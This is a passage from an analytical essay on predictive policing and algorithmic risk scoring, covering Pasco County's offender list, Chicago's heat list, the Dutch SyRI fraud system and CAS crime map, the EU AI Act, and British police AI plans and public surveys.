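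Of the 21 families whose experiences the newspaper described, two parents who were having trouble with their teenagers appreciated the deputies' help, and a third did not mind it. The rest called the checks unhelpful or unbearable. The office objected that the complaints came from a handful of people out of 12,000 checks, but those checks included repeat visits to a much smaller number of homes, and deputies visited about 200 of them more than ten times. The reporters had sought out the most visited addresses, so their interviews show how families experienced frequent checks, not how a typical listed person felt.

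Nobody seems to have surveyed the whole county. Nocco campaigned on the programme in 2012 and won, and most voters would never have had a deputy visit their home because of it. A programme like this can be popular with the public while the few families it harms lose all trust in the police.

### Why a listed person could not contest the score

The sheriff's office did not publish the list or write to the people on it. The Institute for Justice says that nobody received notice and that there was no way to challenge a listing. But the office's manual told deputies to inform people during checks that they had been selected, and some families did learn this at the door. Jones swore he did not know of the programme until 2020, more than four years after deputies first came to his house. The judge found a genuine dispute about what notice people had received.

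Hearing from a deputy that someone is on the list is not much use without the reasons for the listing. Sheila Smith's teenage son was on the list, and deputies kept coming to her house looking for him while he was under house arrest at his grandmother's, in another county. The sheriff's office said it had arrested him three times, twice for breaking into cars and once for burgling a home, but state records showed only two arrests. An extra burglary arrest added three points, which could easily decide whether someone made the top 100. The office did not explain the discrepancy, and the Smiths had no hearing at which to raise it.

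Correctability is one of Leventhal's criteria for a fair procedure, and Pasco's program failed it at every stage. A listed person could not see the score, find out which arrests and suspicions it included, or ask anyone to review the analysts' decision. The good reasons police sometimes have for keeping an investigation secret hardly apply here, because focused deterrence works only if people know that the police are watching them. Deputies were already telling people this at the door and could have given them a copy of the score at the same time.

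Outsiders also had trouble getting information. The newspaper needed lawyers to obtain the list of names. According to Southern Legal Counsel, which led a separate lawsuit, a Florida appeals court ruled that the office had broken the state's public records law by refusing to release documents about the programme.

The office did write to people in a later programme for adults with records of violent or drug crime, which it ran with a federal research grant. The letter, quoted in the State Appellate Defender Office's *Pasco County Sheriff Initiates Prolific Offender Program*, opened with "We are pleased to inform you that you have been selected" and said the recipient had been picked through an "unbiased, evidence-based risk assessment". This gave people formal notice, but the word "unbiased" did not tell them what was in the assessment.

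### What the 2024 settlement settled

Taylor, Heilman, Deegan and Jones sued in March 2021. In August 2024 the judge ruled that the written policy was not unconstitutional on its face, but left for trial whether deputies had violated the residents' rights in carrying it out. The two sides settled in December, just before the trial.

Under the *Settlement Agreement and Release* (2024), the four residents received a total of $105,000 from an insurance fund for Florida sheriffs. Police, like any other visitor, may walk up to a front door and knock. The agreement states that the checks on these four homes went beyond that permission, in part because they took place at night, and interfered with family relationships and personal liberty. The sheriff promised not to resume a similar programme of repeated visits without suspicion, and the court kept the power to enforce the agreement.

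The Institute for Justice went a little too far when it announced that the sheriff had admitted violating the Constitution, because the settlement agreement also records that the sheriff denies liability. Families who wanted the sheriff to accept that the visits were wrong did not get that. In a statement printed in Reason's *Pasco County Sheriff Will End Predictive Policing Program to Settle Lawsuit* (2024), the sheriff's office said it would "never apologize for keeping our community safe" and called the settlement "strictly a financial decision".

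By then the visits had mostly stopped, falling from roughly 2,500 a year before the newspaper's investigation to 229 in 2021 and two in 2022. The sheriff attributed the end of the programme to staff shortages and the need to deal with fentanyl. In January 2023 the office started a list of "focused offenders", which uses no objective scoring and still allows checks, though not random ones. The old formula was crude, but a list based only on officers' judgement could be even harder to contest, because there are no points to dispute.

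### Chicago's list of likely shooters and victims

The Chicago police, by contrast, used their Strategic Subject List, often called the heat list, to try to identify people likely to shoot someone or get shot. According to Open Casebook's *Chicago PD Predictive Policing*, the list drew on people's closeness to gun violence and their relationships with known shooters and victims. The department could therefore consider someone at risk because a friend had been shot. The 2013 pilot covered 426 people, whose names went to local commanders so that police could intervene before any violence. Upturn, a research and advocacy group, reported that the police tripled their use of the list in three years.

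In *Predictions put into practice*, Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016) evaluated the pilot for RAND. To look for a citywide effect, they estimated from the earlier trend how many homicides there would have been without the programme. To measure the effect on individuals, they matched people on the list with unlisted people who, judging by their records, had been about as likely to be listed, then compared the two groups on five measures of gun violence.

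According to Fortune (2016), people on the list were no more or less likely than the others to become victims, but they were more likely to be arrested for gun violence. The programme had no effect on the city's broader crime patterns. Matching can account only for traits in the records, so the listed people may have been more dangerous in ways the researchers could not see. John Hollywood, one of the three researchers, offered another explanation, saying the programme "just got lost" among other police initiatives until officers needed to find suspects. If so, the list mostly helped police arrest people it was partly intended to protect. The result is also weak evidence on whether a serious offer of help would have worked, since few people seem to have received one.

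Robert McDaniel was 22 when a police commander, Barbara West, came to his home in the summer of 2013. He had several arrests but only one minor conviction, and no gun offences, according to Knight Science Journalism. West knew that his best friend had been killed, and warned McDaniel that he could be too. Police could reasonably see this warning as a kindness, but his neighbours saw officers visiting a man they had not arrested and concluded that he was an informer. Attackers later shot him twice, as Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice* recounts.

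Nobody can prove that the visit led to the shooting. The list had rated McDaniel at high risk of violence, and he might have been shot anyway. But his account shows why a correct prediction does not always vindicate a programme, since the prediction may come true because the police acted on it. A letter or a call from someone other than the police might have given him the same warning without alerting his neighbours.

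Miles Wernick, who designed the list, said it assessed the risk of violence "in an unbiased, quantitative way". AlterNet (2014) reported that the department refused to give the list to the news site The Verge, so outsiders could not check his claim. The city's inspector general later found that the programme was unfair and relied on outdated and inaccurate data. The police quietly dropped it in November 2019. Los Angeles had already stopped scoring individuals under its LASER programme. The inspector general there found that half of the 637 people in the database had at most one arrest for violent crime.

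### The trouble with predicting rare crimes

Wernick compared the list to medical findings about smoking, which greatly raises the risk of lung cancer even though most smokers never get it. The comparison is fair, but it also implies a problem with home visits, because police may go to the doors of many people who would never be involved in violence.

Imagine that a city scores 100,000 people, of whom 200 will be involved in a shooting in the next year. The model is good by the standards of the field. It flags 80% of those 200 people and only 5% of everyone else. That gives 160 correct flags and 4,990 false ones, so the hit rate is 160 out of 5,150, or about 3.1%. In general, if p is the share of people who will be involved, s the share of them that the model flags, and f the share of everyone else that it flags:

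hit rate = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

When the predicted outcome is very rare, even a low false-positive rate produces far more false flags than correct ones, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If the engineers cut the false-positive rate from 5% to 0.5%, the share of flags that are correct would still be only about 24%.

Supporters can correctly point out that people flagged by the first model are more than 15 times as likely as the average person to be involved in a shooting, but the prediction is still almost certainly wrong about any one flagged person. Which of these facts matters more depends on what the police do next. Offering counselling to 5,150 people to reach 160 might be money well spent, but treating them all as suspects would mean harassing about 31 people by mistake for each one the police were right about.

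This objection is weaker in Pasco, where the list covered mostly property crime by people with several recent arrests, who reoffend far more often than the average person commits a shooting. The sheriff's office acknowledged in its manual that being on the list "does not guarantee that the individual will reoffend". But more accurate predictions would not have justified fining Heilman for her chickens, because the office had never predicted that she would commit a crime.

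### Border Patrol and the flagged driver

American drivers can now come under suspicion without learning that a system flagged them. The Associated Press reported in November 2025 that the US Border Patrol collects number-plate readings from around the country and uses an algorithm to flag cars whose journeys look suspicious. Agents can then tip off local police, who stop the car for something minor, such as speeding or failing to signal. Reports in 2026 said the programme also uses financial data.

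Like the long grass in Pasco, the traffic offence gives the police a reason to act. It may be real, but it is not why they chose that car. Jones and Heilman could at least tell from the repeated visits that the deputies had come for some reason other than their gardens. A driver whom police stop once sees no such pattern, and may contest the ticket without knowing about the flag.

Smuggling is also likely to be very rare. If one journey in 10,000 involved smuggling, and the algorithm caught every smuggler while flagging just 1% of innocent journeys, about 99% of the flagged drivers would be innocent. An officer who searches one of them and finds nothing can write a warning for the missed signal, and the driver will probably think the stop was bad luck.

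## The Netherlands: a fraud-detection system aimed at chosen neighbourhoods

The Dutch government could also search the records of whole districts and put people under suspicion without telling them. Its Systeem Risico Indicatie (SyRI, or "system risk indication") linked files from different public agencies to find people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour fraud. The system had a legal basis from January 2014. Four local authorities used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government’s fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). In February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the rules behind it.

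### From linked records to a risk report

Dutch officials were linking records to catch fraud well before the SyRI law. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) describes Waterproof, a 2005 project in which officials in 65 municipalities used water consumption to check the living arrangements of people on social assistance. Presumably, someone who claimed to live alone but used enough water for two would attract attention. After the data protection authority criticised the project, investigators moved the work into a closed computing environment known as the "black box".

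Under the SyRI law, the minister of social affairs could run a project only if at least two public bodies asked for one. Their request had to state the project's aim, the data each body would supply and the model that would assess the risk. Municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate and two national social insurance agencies could take part. The police and prosecutors could not request a project, but they could ask for its results.

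The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, fines, taxes, property, housing, education, pensions, debts, benefits and permits. It excluded health records, except for whether a person had health insurance. The court found it hard to imagine any type of personal data that the list did not cover.

A government-designated foundation merged the files and replaced names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Its software then checked the coded records against a set of indicators, each worth a number of points. If a person, company or address scored above a cut-off, the foundation restored the names and sent the data to the labour inspectorate. Analysts there decided which cases deserved investigation, and the minister issued a risk report on each of those. A risk report was not a finding of fraud, and no agency could punish someone based on it alone.

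Suppose a woman receives social assistance as a single person, and 10 points would make her a potential hit. The tax authority pays her a healthcare allowance at the rate for couples, which adds six points. Someone else at her address claims a housing allowance for a different address, which adds five, so she is flagged. She may be hiding a partner, or she may have separated last month and be waiting for the tax authority to update its files. She could probably clear this up with a phone call if she knew which records disagreed. The government gave mismatches like these as examples, but the point values here are invented because it kept the real ones secret.

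The government told the court that rarer indicators earned more points, but rarity alone is a poor guide to fraud. If 1% of honest claimants and 1% of dishonest ones rent several garages, renting several garages is rare but doesn't help tell them apart. A mismatch that appears in 10% of honest claimants' files and 50% of dishonest claimants' files is much more common but multiplies the odds of fraud by five. The points also depended on other factors, so the designers may have allowed for this, but nobody outside the government could check.

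Residents learned very little about these projects. The minister had to announce each one in the Government Gazette, which few people read. Officials had drafted a letter that municipalities could send to residents, and the project covering Bloemhof and Hillesluis in Rotterdam used it, but the law did not require them to send it. Nobody had to tell people about a risk report on them, which could stay on file for two years. People could ask whether the register of reports included them, but they would first have to suspect that it did.

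### The search in "problem districts"

Between 2008 and 2014, officials used SyRI or its forerunners in 22 anti-fraud projects. Of the 21 they completed, 19 focused on particular neighbourhoods. The minister said these projects were meant to improve living conditions and that teams also offered care and support to people who tended to avoid it. Like the deputies' visits in Pasco County, the projects combined an offer of help with a search for wrongdoing.

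After the law took effect, the government launched five more projects. Two were in Rotterdam, first in the Afrikaander neighbourhood and later in Bloemhof and Hillesluis. Two others covered the Schalkwijk district of Haarlem and what the government called vulnerable neighbourhoods in Capelle aan den IJssel. The fifth was called GALOP II. In 2019 residents of Bloemhof and Hillesluis protested with support from the trade union federation FNV, and Rotterdam withdrew from the project there before the court ruled.

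The government could compare the debts, taxes and benefits of an honest family in Bloemhof without doing the same for an identical family in a richer district. Its best defence would be that fraud was more common in Bloemhof, so searching there caught more fraud for each innocent household examined. That argument would be reasonable if the evidence came from something other than earlier searches of the same districts. Otherwise the projects would create a feedback loop, because officials detect more fraud in a district they have searched even if the true rate there is no higher.

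The law could also carry this distortion into the model. Agencies had to report the outcome of each risk report, and the inspectorate could use the results to adjust the indicators, but those results came only from places the government already considered problem districts. Flint's researchers dealt with a similar problem by checking pipes at homes nobody had a special reason to suspect. The Dutch government could have gathered better evidence by running SyRI on a random sample of addresses across the country, but searching those records would have intruded on the privacy of more people with no sign of fraud against them.

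### The court's balancing test

A coalition of civil rights groups, an association of psychotherapists' practices and two writers sued the state in 2018, and the FNV joined them. The claimants relied mainly on Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life, home and correspondence. A government may interfere with this right only if the interference has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society for one of the aims the article lists, which include the country's economic well-being.

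The court threw out the writers' own claims because they could not show any concrete link between their lives and data in SyRI. A resident of one of the five project areas might have been able to show a link, but anyone else would have struggled because the system sent no notices. The case went ahead because Dutch law lets interest groups sue on behalf of the public.

Both sides agreed that SyRI interfered with private life and that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but they disagreed about whether there was a pressing need for SyRI. The government estimated social security fraud at €153 million and welfare fraud at between €500 million and €1 billion. The claimants did not contest these figures but argued that SyRI projects had produced no results. The court replied that Article 8 did not require the government to show in advance that the system worked, and it accepted that the need was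 pressing enough without deciding whether SyRI had caught much fraud.

The government lost on proportionality because the court found that the law did not strike a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. The court gave most weight to transparency. The law did not identify the indicators, describe the model or explain how the inspectorate had tested it. The court could not see how people could defend themselves against a risk report without this information, or how those the system had cleared could know that officials had used their data properly.

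The secrecy also hampered the judges. The government described SyRI as a simple decision tree that compared existing facts, but the Council of State, an official advisory body, had linked it to self-learning systems. The court worked on the assumption that SyRI did not use deep learning, but said it could not verify the government's description because it had never seen the model. It also noted that the law would have allowed a more complex model.

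The amount of data was also a problem, because fifteen agencies could each share one harmless-looking file and together produce an intrusive picture of a household. Each agency assessed whether its own files were necessary for a project, but these separate checks were a weak safeguard, and no independent body assessed the combined search beforehand. The committee that advised the minister consisted of agencies with an interest in catching fraud. One member, the labour inspectorate, could also take part in a project and analysed the hits.

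The claimants argued that searching only problem districts would turn up more irregularities there and so reinforce the districts' bad reputation, which would affect even residents with no risk report. At the hearing, the government confirmed that it had used SyRI only in such districts. The court held that this was not necessarily disproportionate. But it saw a risk that the system would make biased connections based on poverty or an immigration background, and without access to the model it could not tell whether the safeguards were enough. Human analysts checked the hits for errors, but how they made the final selection was also secret.

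The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that Philip Alston, then the UN's expert on extreme poverty and human rights, had warned the court in a written brief about threats to "the poorest in society". In a statement that Scoop published as *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), Alston called the decision one of the first of its kind anywhere. OpenGlobalRights' *Landmark judgment from Netherlands on digital welfare states* described it as a victory especially for residents of the targeted neighbourhoods. The ruling freed them from the searches, though some may have wanted the government to catch neighbours who cheated.

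The judges thought that trust was a reason both to fight fraud and to protect privacy. Fraud can weaken support for a benefits system, and people who doubt that the government will protect their privacy may be less willing to give it accurate information. The court presented this as plausible reasoning and did not cite a survey.

### Would openness help people cheat?

The government said it kept the model and indicators secret because people could otherwise change their behaviour to avoid detection. This is plausible for some indicators. When explaining the law to parliament, the government had mentioned a person who rents several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registers several vehicles in a short time. A fraudster who knew about this indicator could rent the next garage in someone else's name.

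It is weaker where the indicator is a contradiction between two claims. If people learn that officials compare claims for the couples' allowance with claims for social assistance as a single person, some will correct their records and give up money they should not have had, as the government wanted. Others will tell both agencies the same lie, which makes them harder to catch but may also cost them the couples' allowance.

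The risk that people will game the system depends on how much an agency discloses and to whom. Publishing the exact points and the cut-off would help a careful cheat far more than publishing a general list of indicators. Telling one woman after an investigation that two of her records disagreed would reveal little to anyone else. An independent auditor could test the whole model without publishing any of it. That risk could justify keeping some details from the public, but it does not explain why the government gave the court nothing it could verify.

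The court objected to secrecy "without further legal safeguards to compensate for this lack of insight", but it did not hold that every model must be public. A new law with independent testing, notice to those affected and a way to challenge errors might therefore be lawful even if some indicators stayed secret. The court also refused to order the government to hand over the models from two projects, noting that the claimants could request them through a separate administrative procedure.

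The judgment left several other points undecided:

- whether the SyRI law was clear and accessible enough to count as a proper legal basis
- whether a risk report was an automated decision of the kind that the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts
- whether SyRI broke other specific GDPR rules, or the Convention's rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy

The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone, and it accepted that agencies may use risk profiles in principle. It also left in place the separate article that lets agencies exchange data to fight fraud. SyRI had ended, but residents of Bloemhof could not be sure that officials would never link their files again.

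### What the AI Act bans, and what it delays

The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, four years after the judgment. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely by profiling that person or judging their personality. In March 2026 the Dutch justice minister, Van Weel, confirmed in written answers that the police may not use such systems (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, 2026).

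Much depends on the word "solely". The Act exempts AI that supports a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Pasco's scores relied heavily on arrests, so a European police force with a similar list might argue that it was not using profiling alone. The argument seems weak to the extent that an arrest for an old burglary is no evidence of a new one, but a court would have to decide. SyRI might have fallen outside the Act because the Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, which is roughly how the government described SyRI.

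Place-based prediction falls outside the ban because a forecast about a street is not an assessment of a person. The Act also lists high-risk uses, which are legal but subject to strict requirements, and the entries on predicting crime likewise refer to individuals. Van Weel summarised these entries more loosely as systems meant to predict an offence or reoffending, which might seem to include crime maps. Treating maps more leniently has some logic because they don't identify anyone by name, but being stopped is much the same experience for a teenager whether officers are acting on a map or a list.

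The Act requires systems on the high-risk list to have risk management, suitable data, technical documentation, human oversight and adequate accuracy. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these requirements for law enforcement systems, among others, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The requirements will now apply to this group from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

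If a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects someone, Article 86 gives them the right to have the agency explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk list, it is doubtful that people can make much use of it before the rest of the high-risk rules apply. Even then, it will do little for people who never learn that a system flagged them, or for a household that objects to the patrols on its street but has received no individual decision.

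For now, Dutch residents have the ban, the GDPR and Article 8 of the Convention, but not the full set of high-risk safeguards. In June 2026 Amnesty International called for a wider ban, covering all risk profiling algorithms in government, and urged agencies to stop using them at once (Van Trigt 2026, *Amnesty International*). In a police project in Roermond, cameras recorded the number plate, make, model and year of passing cars, and an algorithm sent "hits" to officers. Vice reports that Amnesty had already called this project discriminatory by design because its target, "mobile banditry", excluded crimes by Dutch nationals.

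### The police map that looked only at places

The Dutch police had their own place-based system, the Crime Anticipation System (CAS), which the Amsterdam police developed in 2014, according to Rienks and Schuilenburg (2020). The journal article *Predictive policing* reports that CAS spread to the whole country in 2019, making the Netherlands the first nation to use predictive policing on a national scale.

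CAS divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres, about two thirds the size of a PredPol box. In its last version it used two main indicators, which the Algorithm Register's *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* describes. One was the number of recent crimes of a given type in or around the square over 12 weeks. The other was the number of known suspects of that type of crime who lived nearby. CAS combined them by logistic regression, a standard method for turning indicators into a probability between 0 and 1. In simplified form, with x₁ for crimes and x₂ for suspects:

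probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂))

The model estimates a, b₁ and b₂ from past records. Suppose they are −4, 0.5 and 0.3. A square with two recent burglaries and no known suspects nearby gets a probability of 4.7%, while a square with one burglary and three suspects gets 6.9%. The second square ranks higher despite having fewer burglaries, so its residents could see more patrols because of who lives near them.

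Police staff then combined the map with other information before recommending where to send officers. Van Weel told parliament that CAS never assessed a person or a population group, and that its data came from crime reports by citizens and businesses. He did not mention the count of suspects. That count is hard to reconcile with his description of the data, because a victim's report often names no suspect and the police have to identify one. CAS did not score individuals, but where suspects lived helped determine which squares it marked.

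Until the end of 2022, CAS also used neighbourhood statistics on income, age, household composition and social status. Once it stopped using them, a square no longer scored higher simply because its residents were poor. Poverty could still affect the map indirectly if the police had identified more suspects in poor areas or people there reported more crime. When asked whether he could rule out closer surveillance of districts with many residents of migrant background, Van Weel said CAS's results might have led to more intensive supervision in some districts.

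He also said that the police had received warnings about discrimination but no indication that any had occurred. This is weak reassurance, because residents who see more officers on the street have no reason to connect them with a square on a map, and so no reason to complain about CAS. When an MP asked how many people the police had checked only because they were in a risk area, Van Weel gave no number and said that the law did not allow checks on that basis alone.

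The police phased out CAS from 1 December 2025. Van Weel said it had helped several police teams, but that its exact operational value was unclear, it no longer met current standards, and the benefits would not justify the work of fixing it. Debrauwer and Davidson (2026) reported in *Politie-algoritme ‘voorspelde’ jarenlang misdaad. Zonder bewijs dat het werkte* that the algorithm had forecast crime for years without proof that it worked. SyRI ended because judges could not examine it, whereas the police gave up CAS after their own review. The public did not get good evidence of how accurate either system had been.

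### Looking up an algorithm

The Algorithm Register is a public website where Dutch government bodies describe the algorithms they use. Its entry on CAS gives the system's purpose, legal basis, data and method. It also states, as a disadvantage, that an area with few crime reports may still need police. The entry names the police's human rights assessment but does not list the risks they found.

The police published the indicators of a tool meant to stop burglars, which is far more than residents, or even judges, learned about SyRI. They apparently did not worry much about burglars gaming the tool. They had less reason to, since a burglar cannot easily change where last month's burglaries happened. Agencies can probably disclose indicators most safely when people cannot manipulate them.

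A resident could still not learn from the entry whether CAS had marked their square, how often its forecasts were right or why a patrol car had come. The entry makes the system more accessible to outsiders but does not explain particular decisions. Dutch researchers have tested in experiments whether explaining decisions raises trust. The register is also incomplete. Van Weel told parliament that the police publish reviews of their riskier systems there only after finishing them, and only if the results can be public. A resident who finds no entry therefore cannot conclude that the police have no algorithm.

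A public register also informs only the people who check it. The police updated the CAS entry on 12 December 2025 to show that the system was out of use, but the update seems to have attracted little attention. More than two months later, the newspaper NRC reported that the police had "quietly" stopped using it, and an MP then asked the minister about it.

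## Britain: public opinion during a national expansion of police AI

The British government announced plans for a national crime map less than four months before the Dutch police began phasing out theirs. It wants the map to cover England and Wales by 2030. Meanwhile, police forces are adopting many other kinds of AI, and researchers have surveyed thousands of people about these tools. The surveys provide much more evidence about attitudes to police AI in general than about how people would feel if police used it to send officers to their own street, or to the next street instead.

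### Local tools and a national map

About three quarters of UK police forces use technology to try to predict crime, according to *Automated Racism*, a February 2025 report by the human rights group Amnesty International UK. Some tools map likely crime locations, while others assess individuals' risk of being involved in crime. The count depends on what qualifies as prediction. *Police.AI*, a 2026 commentary from the security think tank RUSI, mentions only "several forces", and its examples range from forecasting demand for police to managing the risk of domestic abuse. Estimating how many calls a force will receive is very different from scoring a named person. RUSI also notes that the Ministry of Justice reportedly began a Homicide Prevention Project, which it has since renamed "sharing data to improve risk assessment".

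The national map was announced in August 2025, in *AI to help police catch criminals before they strike*. The government asked universities and companies to find ways to join up data from police, councils and social services, and offered £4 million for prototypes by April 2026. That month UKRI, the public body that funds research, began a second phase. The map will now show which streets have the most theft, anti-social behaviour, retail crime, knife crime and violence against women and girls, according to Science & Technology in Policing's *UKRI Launch a £50m Research and Innovation Programme* (2026). Pilot projects will use it alongside community work and other measures. They aim to cut the crimes they target by 30%, starting with knife crime.

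The map will forecast where crime is likely to occur, but the government's announcement lists "behavioural patterns of known offenders" among the map's data. Like the Dutch map, which counted the suspects living near each square, it could mark a street partly because of who lives there. Police find many illegally carried knives by searching people, so the map could also create a feedback loop for knife crime if it counts those finds. The announcement does not specify whether it will.

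### The Home Office's case

The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, launched a national centre called PoliceAI on 10 June 2026, with £75 million over three years (Science & Technology in Policing, *Launch of PoliceAI*, 2026). The centre has about 50 staff (National Police Chiefs' Council, *New AI centre to free up frontline time, speed up justice*), who test AI products and help the 43 forces of England and Wales adopt them. The first-year priorities in the ministry's factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), include software for preparing case files, analysing CCTV and transcribing speech, but do not include crime prediction.

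The government's main argument is that AI will save time. Ministers expect it to free about six million hours of police time a year by 2028, according to Police Professional's *Government says PoliceAI could save 6 million officer hours a year* (2026). At 1,700 hours per full-time job, that equals about 3,500 jobs, or some 80 per force. In one kidnapping case, police used AI to get through 800 hours of footage in three hours, according to Government Technology's *Government launches PoliceAI*. This example offers little guidance on predictive tools, because officers can check a clip that the software picks out by watching it, but they can't check a forecast that way.

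The Home Office also argues that one national team can check a product's accuracy and bias once, whereas 43 forces would each have to repeat the check or might skip it. This is a good argument, since a small force is unlikely to have the statisticians to question a vendor's figures. But chief constables, not PoliceAI, will still decide whether using a tool is ethical. They answer to locally elected police and crime commissioners, whose posts the government plans to abolish and replace.

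RUSI supports the centre but sees a conflict between the government's aims of reducing officers' paperwork and using predictive tools, which depend on the records officers write. Sloppier records would make the forecasts worse, and a national system could spread the resulting errors to every force.

The expansion is also selective. The Home Office is paying for 40 more live facial recognition units, whose cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. According to the factsheet, the units will go to "high crime hot spots" and town centres. People who live or shop there will have their faces scanned much more often than people elsewhere.

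### Ban the tools or regulate them?

Amnesty International UK wants governments across the UK to prohibit predictive policing. It argues that police already treat racial minorities unfairly, so software that learns from police data automates racism. Its *Ban predictive policing* says the tools treat "entire communities as potential criminals". Until a ban is in place, Amnesty wants people subjected to these systems to have the right to know about them and to challenge police decisions based on them.

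The Safety Not Surveillance coalition, which includes Amnesty and is led by the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, also wrote to the Home Secretary in July 2024 to demand an outright ban on predictive policing and biometric surveillance (Open Rights Group, *Artificial Intelligence*). The coalition also objects to how the expansion is happening. In its invitation to a September 2026 public meeting in south London, it opposed policing without "fully-informed consent", particularly from racialised and marginalised communities (Open Rights Group, *Safety Not Surveillance London Townhall*).

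Liberty, a civil liberties group, also calls predictive algorithms discriminatory, but in *Demand Limits on Police AI* it asks mainly for rules. It wants independent tests before police use any system, a ban on systems that prove unsafe or discriminatory, a named person responsible for every AI-assisted decision, and a regulator to enforce these rules. Anyone affected by such a decision would have to receive enough information to understand and challenge it. This is fairly simple when a system gives one person a risk score, but harder when it maps crime by street, because hundreds of residents might need a letter every time the map changed. Liberty also wants a traceable record of each decision, which suits crime maps better because an auditor could use the record to check a year of patrols at once.

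The choice between a ban and regulation depends partly on whether better data and testing can remove the bias. They might remove much of it from burglary maps based on victims' reports, although Akpinar and colleagues' simulation of Bogotá shows how much unequal reporting can distort even those maps. The campaigners' case for a ban seems much stronger for scores based on stops or arrests, because it is hard to find any record of the offences involved that does not depend on where the police looked. A ban on predictive tools would also cover uses that few people object to, such as forecasting the demand for officers, unless it was drafted to exclude them.

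Some of the map's supporters have reservations. In the government's press release, Tracey Burley, chief executive of the charity St Giles, warned that "certain communities risk being unfairly profiled" and asked for early help and action on poverty alongside the technology.

The EU's AI Act bans predicting crime solely from personal profiles, but British police do not have to follow it. The European Convention on Human Rights does apply in Britain, so claimants could make the same argument about a secret model as in the Dutch SyRI case, although that ruling does not bind British courts. Computer Weekly reported in June 2026 that the government plans a Police Reform Bill with a legal framework and a single regulator for facial recognition. The Home Office says the framework would cover biometrics, facial recognition and "similar technologies", a phrase that would not obviously include a crime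 map.

### What residents can look up

For now, residents can use Amnesty's interactive map to check whether their local police try to predict crime. It names any predictive tool the force uses and lists the area's demographics and stop and search rate. The map is useful, but Amnesty made it for a campaign, and a high search rate in an area where police use a tool does not show that the tool caused it.

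Police also publish individual crimes each month with street-level locations, according to *About data.police.uk*. Residents of England, Wales and Northern Ireland can therefore compare recorded crime on their street with that on the next street, but they cannot see which street a model ranked higher or where officers went as a result.

The government has promised a public registry of police AI. In January 2026, techUK's *New national AI policing centre set to help forces benefit from technology* reported that the registry would show people how their local force uses AI. The Home Office says each entry will describe what a tool does, why the force uses it, its risks and how the force reduces them. It expects chief constables to fill in the registry and says it will act if they don't. A first version was due by autumn 2026, according to *UK Home Office launches £75M 'PoliceAI' to capitalise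 on artificial intelligence*.

The registry may have large gaps, because the Home Office expects its disclosure rules to match the exemptions in freedom of information law. Those exemptions let public bodies withhold, among other things, information whose release could hamper crime prevention, and a force could argue that this covers almost any detail of a predictive tool. Even a complete entry would not show residents why a patrol car keeps driving past, and neither do entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register.

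UKRI says in *How can we use the power of data to make streets safer?* that the lack of a single view of crime has long held back public understanding as well as policing. That is a reason to let the public see the national map, but the government's announcement describes the map as a tool for police and their partners.

Independent experts will examine police use of AI in Cambridgeshire, according to Elworthy's *New Cambridgeshire panel to scrutinise police use of AI* (2026). On 25 November 2026, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee opened an inquiry into whether new police technologies deliver the benefits that ministers expect (*New inquiry*, 2026).

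### A national survey

The largest survey on the subject is *Citizen Consultation on the Police Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), by CENTRIC, a security research centre at Sheffield Hallam University. CENTRIC questioned 10,114 people aged 14 and over between April and June 2025 and found that 61.3% supported police use of AI and 19.1% opposed it.

More people trusted the police to use AI to support their decisions (54.9%) than trusted AI to make decisions on its own (36.0%), and 39.7% distrusted it in that role. The most common worry was that police would blame the AI when something went wrong, followed by errors and bias against particular groups. People worried less about errors affecting themselves.

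Respondents also expected the benefits to go mostly to the police. About two thirds thought AI would make police better at solving crimes, but only 47.0% thought it would improve their own safety, and 35.4% expected no effect on it. This is a reasonable view of tools that speed up paperwork, but it is less encouraging for a crime map, which is meant to make particular streets safer.

CENTRIC recruited its respondents through the online panel of a survey company, Qualtrics, so the survey's error could be larger than the one percentage point or so expected from a random sample of this size. People who join such panels may be more comfortable with technology than those who don't. Only 3.5% of respondents were over 75. There were nearly twice as many Black respondents as Asian ones, although Britain has about twice as many Asian residents as Black residents, and CENTRIC's report describes no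 weighting to correct for this. Trust was 19 points higher for AI that assists officers than for AI that decides alone. That gap is probably reliable, since the same people answered both questions, but the exact level of support is much less certain.

About 11% of respondents, or more than 1,100 people, said they belonged to a group that the police discriminate against. That is enough people to report their answers separately, but the public report gives only the overall figures. Even if most of them opposed police AI, those figures could still show a comfortable majority in favour.

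### Would explanations build trust?

CENTRIC asked people how much each of five measures would make them trust police AI. Explaining the AI and justifying its use did worst, with 30.4% saying this would give them considerable or very high trust and 39.0% saying slight trust or none. The corresponding figures were 33.3% and 35.5% for compensation and redress, and 33.4% and 35.2% for making police change a system that had caused harm. Close monitoring (38.5%) and effective accountability (40.0%) were the only measures that more people said would give them considerable or very high trust than slight trust or none.

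The ranking probably reflects a real preference, since the same respondents rated all five measures. Someone who fears that police will blame the software has good reason to want a person who will answer for it, and may expect any explanation from the police to be an excuse. Three quarters (75.5%) also wanted a mandatory accountability process before police use an AI system, and fewer than a fifth thought there was already enough accountability.

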